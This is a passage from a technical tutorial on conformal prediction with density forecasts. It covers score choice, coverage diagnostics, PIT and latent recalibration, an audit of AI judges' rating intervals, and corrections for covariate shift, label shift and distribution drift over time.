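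The score is a single number however many outcomes there are, so its distribution is easier to estimate than a joint density. If a mixture density network estimates this distribution, F̂ is a weighted sum of normal distribution functions. The average squared coverage gap is at most twice the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated score distributions. Maximum likelihood training minimises an estimate of this average divergence, up to a constant.

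The paper tests the correction on normally distributed outcomes whose standard deviation varies more than tenfold with a single input. The correction made coverage much more even for three base scores, including the NLL of the true density. With the absolute residual as the base score, a flow trained on 5,000 scores reduced the coverage gap about sevenfold, and most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 scores. Training on 5,000 scores took about 20 seconds on a six-core processor.

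The data for this correction should be separate from the data used to fit f̂. Otherwise overfitting can distort F̂, and the correction might not make coverage more even.

### Simulations and bike-sharing data

Ohn compared several of these methods in simulations with three inputs and a 90% target. Each run used 1,000 points for calibration and 4,000 for fitting. The two-stage method fitted the density to 3,000 of the 4,000 and used the other 1,000 for regression, while HPD-split fitted the density to all 4,000. The outcomes were normal with varying spread, a mixture of four normals of very different widths, or a mixture of a wide normal and a thin ring. The table gives the average distance between conditional coverage and 90%, in percentage points. The partition estimate is a simple density that is constant within cubes of the input space.

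| Data | Outcomes | NLL, true density | HPD, true density | HPD, network | Two-stage, network | HPD, partition | Two-stage, partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Four normals | 2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Four normals | 5 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Ring | 2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
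| Ring | 5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

In four of the six settings, the HPD value computed from an estimated density gave more even coverage than the NLL computed from the true density. The NLL sets with the true density had 3% to 36% less total volume than the ideal sets with 90% coverage at every input.

The two-stage errors were nearly the same for both density estimates, as the theory predicts. The second stage made coverage more even in every setting with the partition estimate, but only in the two hardest settings with the network. It made coverage less even in the other four, where the network's density was already good and the local regression added error.

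With the network density, Sampson and Chan's subtraction score had errors of about 10 points in these two hardest settings. Its total volume was 121 times the ideal in one and 59 times in the other, which suggests that the adjustment often pushed the cut-off to zero or below.

Ohn also tried regressing the HPD values of nearby cases, each computed under the forecast at its own input. This is close to PIT-CP with the HPD value as the base score. With the network density, this method had smaller errors than the two-stage method in four of the six settings. With the partition estimate, it did worse in some settings, including those with four normals or a ring and five outcomes, because the HPD values jump at the edges of the cubes.

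The results on real data were similar. Ohn predicted the logarithms of hourly bike-share rentals by casual and registered users in Washington, D.C., from the hour, temperature and humidity. The data covered 17,379 hours, which Ohn split at random ten times. The table gives the average distance from 90% coverage over 15 groups of test hours. Sampling error alone would produce an average distance of about 1.4 percentage points.

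| Density and method | Coverage error (points) | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Network, HPD-split | 2.1 | 4.28 |
| Network, two-stage | 3.4 | 5.21 |
| Network, regression on HPD values | 2.0 | 4.39 |
| Local polynomial, HPD-split | 3.6 | 5.37 |
| Local polynomial, two-stage | 2.5 | 5.63 |
| Partition, HPD-split | 3.0 | 6.47 |
| Partition, two-stage | 2.5 | 7.17 |

With the network, the two-stage method made the sets 22% larger and coverage less even. Its regression usually pooled hours up to about five hours apart, and commuting changes demand a great deal over that time. Improving the density helped more than adding a second stage. HPD-split with the network had lower error and much smaller sets than two-stage calibration with either of the other densities.

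### Choosing a score

The NLL is the natural choice when all misses are equally bad and the user wants the smallest sets on average. It is also reasonable when the predicted spread hardly varies, because the alternatives then give similar sets. If each forecast matters to a different person, or if hard cases matter most, more even coverage is worth somewhat larger sets.

For a normal density, the scaled residual is enough. For one outcome with a skewed or many-peaked density, the HPD value is quick to compute on a fine grid, and the resulting prediction sets can leave out low-density gaps. For several outcomes modeled with a normalizing flow, latent distance is much faster to compute, and the HPD value is worth the extra sampling only if gaps or small volume matter. A model that only produces samples can use the rank of the PCP distance.

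A single threshold is best with a few hundred calibration points. If certain groups, such as the railway's works routes, need a guarantee, separate thresholds are the most direct solution, but each group needs at least about a hundred calibration points. A learned correction makes sense when the density is visibly unreliable and the user can spare a thousand or more additional cases. Two-stage calibration suits problems with a few inputs, where local regression works well. With many inputs, a neural network for the score distribution is more practical. The user should compare these options on data outside the calibration set and choose one before computing the threshold.

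## Checking the prediction sets and the density forecast

Marginal coverage holds only if the code is right, the user fixed the score before calibration, and the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. To check these conditions, the user counts how many outcomes fall inside their prediction sets in a test set not used to train the model, choose the score, or calibrate. A user who changes the method after seeing the result needs a new test set.

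### Overall coverage

With n calibration points and m test points, the observed coverage varies for two reasons. The coverage given the calibration set, C, follows the Beta distribution described earlier. For a given C, the number of hits among m independent test cases is binomial with success probability C. As Hulsman notes, the total number of hits therefore has a beta-binomial distribution. The variance of the observed coverage is the average binomial variance plus the variance of C:

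E[C(1−C)]/m + Var(C)

For n = m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901, so C has mean 0.9001 and variance 0.0000897. The average of C(1−C) is 0.0898, which makes the first term 0.0000898. The sum is about 0.00018, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 1.34 percentage points. With μ = k/(n+1), the general formula is

μ(1−μ)(n+1+m) / (m(n+2))

A plain binomial calculation would give 0.95 points. This is too small because the calculation ignores the dependence between test cases that share a threshold, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) points out.

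| Calibration points | Test points | Standard deviation of observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | unlimited | 0.9 points |

With 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, about 95% of correct runs give an observed coverage between 87.4% and 92.6%. A result of 88% is therefore normal, but one below 86% or above 94% is about three standard deviations or more from the 90% target and probably indicates an error. Coverage near 10% suggests that the user took the threshold from the wrong end of the sorted scores. Coverage near 100% suggests an infinite threshold or many ties. If coverage is several points too low, the likely causes are a wrong index, a score fitted to the calibration cases, or test cases that differ from the calibration cases.

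### Testing the code by reshuffling

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests averaging coverage over many random splits and comparing the result with a simulation. A clear mismatch probably means a mistake in the implementation. This check takes little compute because it needs only the scores. If no two scores are equal, each random split of a fixed pool gives an independent draw from the beta-binomial distribution, whatever the scores are. The average should therefore be close to k/(n+1), with a standard deviation equal to a single split's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of splits.

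A small n is best because indexing mistakes have a larger effect. If the user divides 1,000 scores into 20 for calibration and 980 for testing, and repeats this 1,000 times, the standard deviation of the average coverage is only 0.2 points. This makes the drop of nearly 5 points from using ⌈(1−α)n⌉ as the index obvious.

Reshuffling the calibration and test cases cannot reveal that the score was fitted to the calibration cases, because it puts some of those cases on each side of the new split. Only the original split into calibration and test sets can reveal this.

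Repeated splits also make poor thresholds look more common than they are because, as Hulsman explains, a finite test set adds variance to the observed coverage. With 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, observed coverage falls below 88% in about 7% of splits, but the threshold's true coverage falls below 88% in only about 2%.

### Coverage within groups

Overall coverage can be correct even when coverage differs widely between inputs, so the user should also check coverage within groups. With the NLL score, the most useful grouping is by predicted noise. The user sorts the test cases by predicted standard deviation, or by the width of the model's own 90% set if the density isn't normal, and computes coverage in each fifth. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the coverage in each fifth is about 2 percentage points. In the railway example with equally common quiet and busy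 routes, true coverage is 96.9% on quiet routes and 83.1% on busy ones, a gap this check would easily detect.

Grouping by the size of the prediction set is a common alternative, but it can mislead with the NLL score because very noisy forecasts can get short sets. In the electricity example with q̂ = 2.0, forecasts with σ̂ of 1 GW and 2.5 GW get intervals of nearly equal length. If the model is correct, these intervals cover 86% and 44% of outcomes respectively. Grouping by size would combine the two kinds of day and show only their average coverage.

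The user should also check groups that matter in practice, such as routes with engineering works, and report the number of cases in each. If 40 of 50 outcomes in a group fall inside their sets, observed coverage is 80%. A group with true coverage of 90% would show coverage this low about 2.5% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence of a problem if the user chose the group in advance.

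If there are no natural groups, the user can form clusters of similar inputs. Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction*, used 25 clusters computed from the training inputs. Their own method calibrates within groups of similar inputs, and they avoided testing it on those same groups because that could have favoured it. They summarised the results with the weighted coverage gap,

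Σ_g (m_g/m) · |coverage in group g − (1−α)|

where m_g is the number of test cases in group g. On average over ten datasets, their method reduced this gap by 14.8% compared with a single threshold and increased the size of the sets by 3.0%.

The gap is positive even when every group has the same true coverage, because each group's observed coverage varies by chance. With 25 groups of 40 cases and true coverage of 90% in each, the gap averages about 3.7 points, so a gap of 4 points would be little evidence of uneven coverage. For the same reason, comparisons between methods should use the same test cases and groups.

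### Searching for the worst slice

Worst-slab coverage, another measure used by Berthier and colleagues, is meant to find problems the user did not anticipate. A slab contains all cases for which a particular linear combination of the inputs lies between two limits. The search tries many combinations and limits and reports the lowest coverage among slabs that contain at least a given share of the test cases.

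When a user estimates coverage in many groups, the lowest estimate is usually below that group's true coverage. Suppose the user checks 20 separate groups of 50 cases, all with true coverage of 90%. The chance that at least one group shows coverage of 80% or less is about 39%, and with 100 groups it is about 92%. For a fixed list of groups, the user can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of groups. With 20 groups and an overall rate of 5%, a group of 50 counts as evidence of undercoverage only if it has at least 13 misses, which means coverage of 74% or less.

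A slab search makes too many overlapping comparisons for this to work well. A better approach is to find the worst slab on one half of the test set and measure its coverage on the other half. The user can also shuffle the hits and misses among the test cases several hundred times, repeat the whole search after each shuffle, and compare the original result with the shuffled ones. The shuffled results show how low the worst slab's coverage would be if coverage did not depend on the inputs.

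Another option is to train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a set will contain the outcome. If its predictions on held-out data are better than a constant prediction of 90%, conditional coverage is not 90% everywhere. Berthier and colleagues also report the excess risk of the target coverage, which is based on this idea.

### Size and empty sets

The mean size of the sets shows how informative they are, but it should be reported with the median and the shares of empty and infinite sets. In the railway example with engineering works, the mean length is 8.75 minutes and the median is 4.77 minutes. A reader can't tell from either number that every works route has an empty set. A single infinite set makes the mean infinite but barely affects the median.

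Prediction set sizes are comparable only between methods with similar coverage. A useful baseline is the set from a model that ignores the inputs and predicts the same density for every case. If the fitted model's sets are not much smaller than this baseline, the model gains little from the inputs.

### What the threshold does not calibrate

The threshold gives one family of sets the right marginal coverage at one α, but it does not change f̂. Means, tail probabilities and other quantities computed from f̂ can still be wrong.

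For a single outcome, the standard check is the probability integral transform (PIT). This is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred:

U = F̂(Y|X)

where F̂ is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. If the density is correct, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a histogram of the PIT values from many test cases should be flat. A U-shaped histogram means that the forecasts are usually too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased.

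Suppose the grid operator's model predicts a normal density with mean 30 GW and standard deviation 1 GW every day, but the true mean is 31 GW. With a large calibration set, the 90% conformal set runs from 27.7 to 32.3 GW and has the right coverage. The PIT values are far from uniform:

| PIT value | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 7.2% |
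| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 12.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | 20.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | 56.3% |

Nearly all the misses are above the interval. The model puts the probability of demand above 32 GW at 2.3%, while the true probability is 15.9%, so an operator who used f̂ to plan reserve capacity would run short about seven times as often as expected. Recalibrating the threshold at other levels would not reveal the bias, because every set would still be centred on 30 GW.

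A flat PIT histogram does not prove that the predicted density is right. A model that ignored the weather and predicted the whole year's distribution of demand every day would still have uniform PIT values. The user should therefore also compare the average NLL of competing models on the test set, since the NLL is lower for forecasts that are both accurate and concentrated.

With several outcomes, the joint cumulative distribution function no longer gives uniform values. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes the usual solution of reducing each case to one number and checking that number's distribution under the model. The number can be, for example, the HPD value or the distance from the origin in a normalizing flow's latent space.

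### Recalibrating the cumulative distribution

Quantile recalibration corrects a density for a single outcome using the distribution of its PIT values. If F_U is the cumulative distribution function of U, the corrected forecast is

F̂′(y|x) = F_U(F̂(y|x))

When U has a continuous distribution, F_U(U) is uniform, so the corrected forecast has uniform PIT values. Differentiating the corrected CDF gives the density g(F̂(y|x)) · f̂(y|x), where g is the density of U. In the biased electricity forecast, the correction restores the true density exactly because the error is the same every day. If the model were too high on some days and too low on others, the correction would be right only on average.

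The user has to estimate F_U from held-out data. The empirical distribution is a step function, which has no density, so the estimate has to be smooth. If the estimate at the i-th smallest of n PIT values is within λ/(n+1) of i/(n+1), the probability that the corrected PIT value is at most a differs from a by no more than (1+λ)/(n+1). For n = 999 and λ = 4, this bound is half a percentage point.

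Dheur's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, compared ways of calibrating neural networks that predict a single outcome. Corrections applied after training gave the best calibration but typically made the NLL worse. Including the recalibration step in the training objective improved the NLL while keeping the forecasts calibrated.

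A user who wants both a corrected density and conformal sets should fit the correction on separate data before computing the calibration scores.

### Recalibrating a normalizing flow

Latent recalibration, which is also part of Dheur's thesis, extends the idea to several outcomes. If the flow is correct, the length of the latent vector z follows the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of outcomes. The method compares this distribution with the lengths observed on held-out data, whose distribution function is F_L, and replaces each length l by

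r(l) = F_L⁻¹(F_χ(l))

where F_χ is the chi distribution function. Sampling from the corrected model means drawing z, rescaling it to length r(‖z‖) without changing its direction, and passing it through the flow. If r is smooth, the corrected density has an explicit formula. An earlier method based on HPD values can only resample points from the model, so it gives no density.

Dheur and Ben Taieb measured calibration error by the average distance between the distribution function of the transformed lengths and that of a uniform variable. This distance ranges from 0 to 0.5. On 29 tabular datasets, the original flows had errors of up to 0.3. The correction consistently reduced these errors and improved the NLL on most datasets. On images with 196,608 numbers each, it reduced the error from 0.47 to 0.009. Dheur and Ben Taieb fitted the correction on validation data for the tables and on training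 data for the images, so the finite-sample guarantee did not apply to these results.

Latent recalibration cannot correct errors in direction. In the biased electricity forecast, z is the demand minus 30 GW, and the method adjusts only its absolute value, so the corrected density is still symmetric around 30 GW. It gives demand above 32 GW a probability of 8.0%, compared with 2.3% in the original forecast and a true probability of 15.9%. Dheur and Ben Taieb acknowledge that latent calibration may miss some kinds of error.

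### Densities from conformal predictive distributions

A conformal predictive distribution applies the rank argument at every level at once. The usual version starts from signed residuals, y − ŷ(x), where ŷ is a point prediction. Adding each calibration residual to the new prediction gives n possible outcomes, each with probability 1/(n+1). The remaining 1/(n+1) goes to plus and minus infinity. With random tie-breaking, the PIT values are exactly uniform for exchangeable data.

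This distribution is a step function with some probability at infinity, so it has no density. In *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions*, Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026) move the probability at infinity to the smallest and largest finite outcomes, which changes the distribution of the PIT by at most 1/(n+1). Dividing the probability between neighbouring outcomes by the distance between them then gives a very noisy density.

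Their quantile-matching method instead uses only K evenly spaced levels. The PIT distribution differs from uniform by at most 1/K + 1/(n+1), or 2.1 percentage points for K = 50 and n = 1,000. They also smooth the tail-corrected distribution with the largest bandwidth that keeps the result within a chosen distance ε of the original, which limits the difference from uniform to ε + 1/(n+1).

The NLL cannot serve as the score here because the score must increase with y, and the NLL of a normal density falls until y reaches the mean and then rises. Plain residuals work, but they give the density the same shape and spread at every input. The signed scaled residual (y−μ̂)/σ̂ lets the spread vary with σ̂.

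| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets with the NLL | Marginal coverage at one α | f̂ stays the same |
| Quantile recalibration | PIT nearly uniform on average over inputs | One outcome only |
| Latent recalibration | Latent lengths nearly correct on average over inputs | Errors in direction remain |
| Quantile matching | PIT nearly uniform on average over inputs | One outcome, and a score that increases with y |

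None of these methods guarantees a correct density at a particular input. If the operator cares about one tail probability, such as that of demand above 32 GW, it helps to compare the predicted probability directly with the observed frequency on the test set.

### An audit of AI judges

Developers often use AI models to rate the answers of other AI models, because human ratings are expensive. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) used conformal prediction to estimate how far such ratings can be trusted. The judges were three vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The main dataset contained 5,717 answers to questions about images, in 14 task categories. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5.

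For each answer, the study recorded the log probabilities that the judge gave to the five possible ratings. Conformal methods then used these five numbers to predict an interval for the human rating. The study split the data randomly in half for calibration and testing, repeated this for ten splits, and targeted 90% coverage. It refers to eight conformal methods, although its results list nine. The table shows five of them for one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B. The maximum interval width is 4.

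| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| R2CCP (binned density) | 90.0% | 3.05 |
| Conformal histogram regression | 88.0% | 2.97 |
| Boosted local method | 86.3% | 3.02 |
| Absolute residual | 89.5% | 3.23 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 99.6% | 3.95 |

Kumar and colleagues preferred R2CCP, the regression-as-classification method of Guha and colleagues, because it met the coverage target with fairly narrow intervals. But the intervals' average width was 3.05, about three quarters of the scale, so they give little information about most individual answers.

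The beta-binomial calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.25 points for average coverage over ten splits with about 2,859 cases in each half, or 0.3 if half of the calibration data went into training. The other methods' shortfalls of 2.0 and 3.7 points are too large to be chance. The study describes training its predictors on the calibration set, which would void the coverage guarantee and could explain the shortfalls.

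*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of text-only judges, had a similar problem. It tested nine methods on summaries and reasoning problems. On the reasoning datasets, with only about 200 cases each, R2CCP covered 84% to 88% of ratings and conformal histogram regression covered 69% to 82%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that there were too few calibration cases. But a small calibration set makes coverage more variable without lowering its average below the target, and these figures are averages over 30 splits. A missing finite-sample correction or a score fitted to the calibration cases is a more likely explanation.

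### Whole-number ratings

A continuous interval is awkward when ratings must be whole numbers, so Sheng and colleagues propose a boundary adjustment that moves its ends to valid ratings. Rounding [2.2, 3.9] inward leaves only the rating 3. This shortens the interval without changing coverage, because it removes only impossible values. Rounding outward gives [2, 4], which can increase coverage.

Kumar and colleagues give the formula for rounding inward, but their R2CCP intervals grew from 3.05 to 3.60 after adjustment and coverage rose from 90.0% to 98.1%, so they must have expanded at least some of the intervals. About 69% of the adjusted intervals spanned more than three quarters of the scale, so if their ends were whole numbers, they included all five ratings. The higher coverage came mostly from ruling out fewer ratings, so it is not evidence of better calibration. Coverage was only 88.9%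 for answers that the human had rated 1, because the judges tended to rate poor answers too highly.

Interval width depended strongly on the task. For LLaVA-Critic, it ranged from 2.08 for judging image aesthetics to 3.50 for questions about infographics. On a separate dataset of 8,726 image captions, with ratings averaged over several people, R2CCP intervals had an average width of 0.68 and 89.9% coverage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals to an easier task and cleaner ratings, but both changed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

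Overconfident judges could still get narrow intervals. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one rating a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, yet it had the narrowest R2CCP intervals, at 2.85. R2CCP trains a small network to predict the human rating from the judge's probabilities, rather than using them as its density, so it can correct systematic overconfidence.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) takes a weighted average of the endpoints of several text judges' intervals, then recalibrates the result on a separate 10% of the data. This preserves the coverage guarantee if the weights are fixed before recalibration. With 200 cases, however, only 20 are left for recalibration, and coverage conditional on those 20 has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

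### How close R2CCP is to the NLL score

The interpolated score of Guha and colleagues is close to the NLL of a binned density, so the main difference lies in how they train the network. Their loss is the expected distance between the outcome and the predicted bins, with a term that favours spread-out predictions:

Σ_j |y − b_j|^p · q_j + τ Σ_j q_j log q_j

where b_j is the centre of bin j, q_j is its predicted probability, and p and τ are constants, set to 0.5 and 0.2 in their experiments. For a given input, the q_j that minimise the average loss are proportional to exp(−E|Y − b_j|^p/τ). These are generally not the true bin probabilities, even with unlimited data. The conformal sets still have valid marginal coverage, but there is no reason to read tail probabilities from q.

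Kumar and colleagues describe a version closer to the NLL. It uses 41 grid points from 0.5 to 5.5, trains the network with cross-entropy, which is the NLL of the bin containing the outcome, and scores each rating by −log p̂. Because the grid is evenly spaced, this score differs from the NLL of a binned density only by a constant. But they also report using the software package released with the original method, so it is unclear which training loss produced their results.

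The intervals are not exactly NLL sets in either case. Human ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a well-trained network should put most of its probability near those values and little between them. An NLL set could then be several separate intervals, but Kumar and colleagues return one continuous range. It would be simpler to predict a probability for each of the five ratings, use its negative logarithm as the score, and return the ratings that score at or below the threshold.

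## When future data differ from the calibration data

Split conformal prediction relies on the new score being equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. If conditions change after calibration, high ranks can become more likely, and coverage then falls below the target. The right correction depends on what has changed and how much the user knows about the change.

### When the noise grows

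Suppose the grid operator's model is right during calibration, and demand is normal with the predicted mean and a standard deviation of 1 GW. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the NLL threshold is 2.27 and the prediction set extends 1.645 GW on either side of the mean. Over the next year, households install solar panels and the true standard deviation rises to 1.5 GW. The model and threshold stay the same, so the set still extends 1.645 GW each way, but it now contains demand on only 73% of days.

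More calibration days from before the change would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise. A change can also make the sets too wide. If the standard deviation had fallen to 0.5 GW, coverage would be 99.9%.

### Weighting for a change in the inputs

The user can correct the threshold exactly if only the distribution of the inputs changes and the change is known. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The outcome must have the same distribution given the input as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, derived the method, which gives each calibration score the weight

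w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old is the density of the inputs during calibration and p_new is their density afterwards. Inputs that will become more common get weights above one.

To see why this works, suppose someone shows us all n+1 cases, including the new one with its outcome, but not which case is new. Under exchangeability, each case is the new one with probability 1/(n+1). Under covariate shift, the joint density if case i is the new one contains p_new(x_i) for that case and p_old for all the others. This equals w(x_i) times a product that is the same whichever case is new. Case i is therefore the new one with probability

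w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1}))

The new score is thus a random draw from the n+1 scores with these probabilities, and it is at or below their weighted 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α. The user does not know the new score, so they place its weight at infinity. As in the unweighted case, this does not affect whether the new score is at or below the quantile. The threshold at a new input x is the smallest t for which

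Σ_i w(x_i) 1{s_i ≤ t} ≥ (1−α)(Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x))

where the sums run over the calibration cases. If no finite t satisfies this, the threshold is infinite. With equal weights, the formula gives the usual k-th smallest score. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so the user needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant. The threshold now depends on x, because w(x) determines how much weight lies at infinity.

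Suppose there are nine calibration scores, each with weight 1, and the new point has weight 3. The calibration scores make up 9/12, or 75%, of the total weight, and the other 25% is at infinity. No finite threshold reaches 90% of the weight, so the 90% prediction set is the whole outcome space. If the new point had weight 1, the calibration scores would make up exactly 90% of the weight, and the threshold would be the largest score. In general, a finite threshold for 90% coverage requires the calibration weights to add up to at least nine times the new point's weight. If p_old is zero at inputs that will occur in future, the ratio is undefined there and the method does not apply.

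In the railway example, quiet and busy routes were equally common during calibration, and the NLL sets covered 96.9% of journeys on quiet routes and 83.1% on busy ones. If a new timetable makes 80% of journeys busy, coverage under the old threshold falls to 85.9%. The correction weights quiet routes by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and busy ones by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. With a large calibration set, the weighted threshold restores 90% coverage and increases the average length from 9.7 to 10.9 minutes. The scaled residual would not need this correction, because it already covers 90% of journeys on each kind of route. As Angelopoulos and colleagues note, coverage of 1−α at every input implies coverage of 1−α under any covariate shift.

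Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They fit a linear regression on a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter, using the absolute residual as the score. They drew a test set from the remaining half so that certain inputs were overrepresented. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights.

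Coverage varied more between splits with the weighted threshold, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine that threshold. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the railway example, 1,000 calibration journeys would have an effective sample size of about 735. Tibshirani and colleagues also ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, with the number of calibration points set to the effective sample size, and coverage varied by nearly the same amount as with weighting. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that coverage given the calibration set approaches its target at the usual 1/√n rate only if the average squared weight is finite. This rate does not depend on the largest possible weight.

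### Estimated weights

The density ratio is rarely known, but the user can estimate it from inputs alone by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. If p̂(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that x is new, the weight is p̂(x)/(1−p̂(x)). On the wing data, both logistic regression and random forests gave average coverage of 91.0%. The random forest sometimes returned a probability of exactly one, which gives an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

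With estimated weights, coverage of at least 1−α is no longer guaranteed. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) gives a lower bound for weights ŵ estimated from separate data and scaled to average one over the calibration distribution:

coverage ≥ 1−α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

The expectation is over the calibration inputs, and the bound holds for any fixed score. The subtracted term is the total variation distance between the true distribution of future inputs and the distribution that the estimated weights imply. If the railway expects 70% of journeys to be busy and the true figure is 80%, the term is 0.1 and the guaranteed coverage is 80%. Actual coverage would be 88.9%, a much smaller loss than the bound allows, because the two kinds of route have fairly similar coverage.

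The user cannot compute this term without knowing w. For missing data, *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates a lower bound on coverage from how well a classifier can distinguish data from the true distribution from data from the estimated one. Easy separation suggests that the weights are poor. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that even when the ratio is known, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

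### A change in the outcomes

Under label shift, the distribution of the outcomes changes, but the distribution of the inputs given the outcome stays the same. The weight w(y) is then the ratio of the new outcome density to the old one. Because the new outcome is unknown, the user has to test each candidate y with a point mass of weight w(y) at infinity, so the threshold varies with y. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the resulting set need not be a bounded interval.

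*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* studies this problem with the negative log predictive density as the score. One motivation is drug discovery, where the training data contain mostly highly active compounds but the user needs predictions for a whole chemical library. The paper assumes that the weights are proportional to exp(βy) for a known β, so a positive β makes high outcomes more common. It compares two ways of adapting the score:

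- Strategy A adjusts the predictive density after training. It multiplies the density by exp(βy) and rescales it to integrate to one. For a normal density with mean μ̂ and variance σ̂², this moves the mean to μ̂ + βσ̂² and leaves the variance unchanged.
- Strategy B adjusts the distribution of the regression coefficients. It shifts their mean by a fixed vector, keeps their covariance, and then adds βσ² to the predicted mean, where σ² is the noise variance alone.

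Both strategies use a weighted threshold. A third method combines the original score with a weighted threshold, and a fourth uses the original score without weights. The experiments used simulated data with 2,000 calibration points, a 90% coverage target and 300 random seeds, and varied β from 0 to 0.6.

The first experiment had 5 features and 2,000 training points. Without weights, coverage fell to 83.9% at β = 0.6, while all three weighted methods stayed at about 90%. Strategy A gave the narrowest intervals and the original score the widest. Strategy B's intervals were wider than strategy A's because strategy B moves the coefficients away from their true values, regardless of the training set's size.

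The second experiment, mentioned earlier, had 50 features and only 50 training points. Unweighted coverage fell to 88.3%, while the weighted methods again stayed at about 90%. At β = 0.6, the average interval width was 11.5 for strategy A and 6.6 for strategy B, which is 43% narrower. Because the predictive variance was large, strategy A moved the predicted mean by about 3.8 on average, although the true mean at a given input had moved by only 0.6. The original score with a weighted threshold gave widths close to strategy B's. The 43% difference therefore arose mostly because strategy A widened the intervals, and there was little to gain from adapting the score.

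These experiments left out the new point's weight, an approximation that becomes valid as the calibration set grows. When all weights are equal, leaving it out is the same as using ⌈(1−α)n⌉ as the quantile index, the mistake described earlier.

When the candidate's own weight is included, the threshold for a 90% target is infinite if that weight exceeds one ninth of the total calibration weight. Since exp(βy) grows without limit when β is positive, the exact set then contains every sufficiently high outcome. A user who wants bounded sets must either accept the approximation or have a reason to cap the weights. In practice, the user must also estimate β, and the inputs may change in ways that label shift does not describe.

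### Adjusting α over time

When outcomes arrive one after another, the user can correct the threshold without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value α_t that they update after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which usually makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If α_t falls below zero, the next set is the whole outcome space, and if it exceeds one, the next set is empty.

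These limits keep α_t between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − number of misses)

The left-hand side is bounded, so the miss rate must approach α:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

This bound holds for any sequence of data. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is 181/T, which falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about 50 years of daily forecasts. A γ of 0.05 would shorten this to 1,900 steps, but the sets would vary much more in size from day to day.

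The guarantee controls the long-run error rate, not the chance of a miss on a given day. Ten misses in a row during a heat wave, followed by 90 hits, still give a miss rate of 10%. Gibbs and Candès use further assumptions, including a small shift and a particular model of how the environment changes, to prove that the chance of error at a single step is close to α on average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift to be known. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past residuals as new data arrive, but keeps the same update of α_t and the same kind of long-run guarantee.

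The adjustment can be slow. In the example where the standard deviation of demand rises from 1 to 1.5 GW, α_t has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.014 if the operator keeps the old calibration scores. With γ = 0.005, α_t takes roughly 80 days to reach 0.05, where coverage is still 81%.

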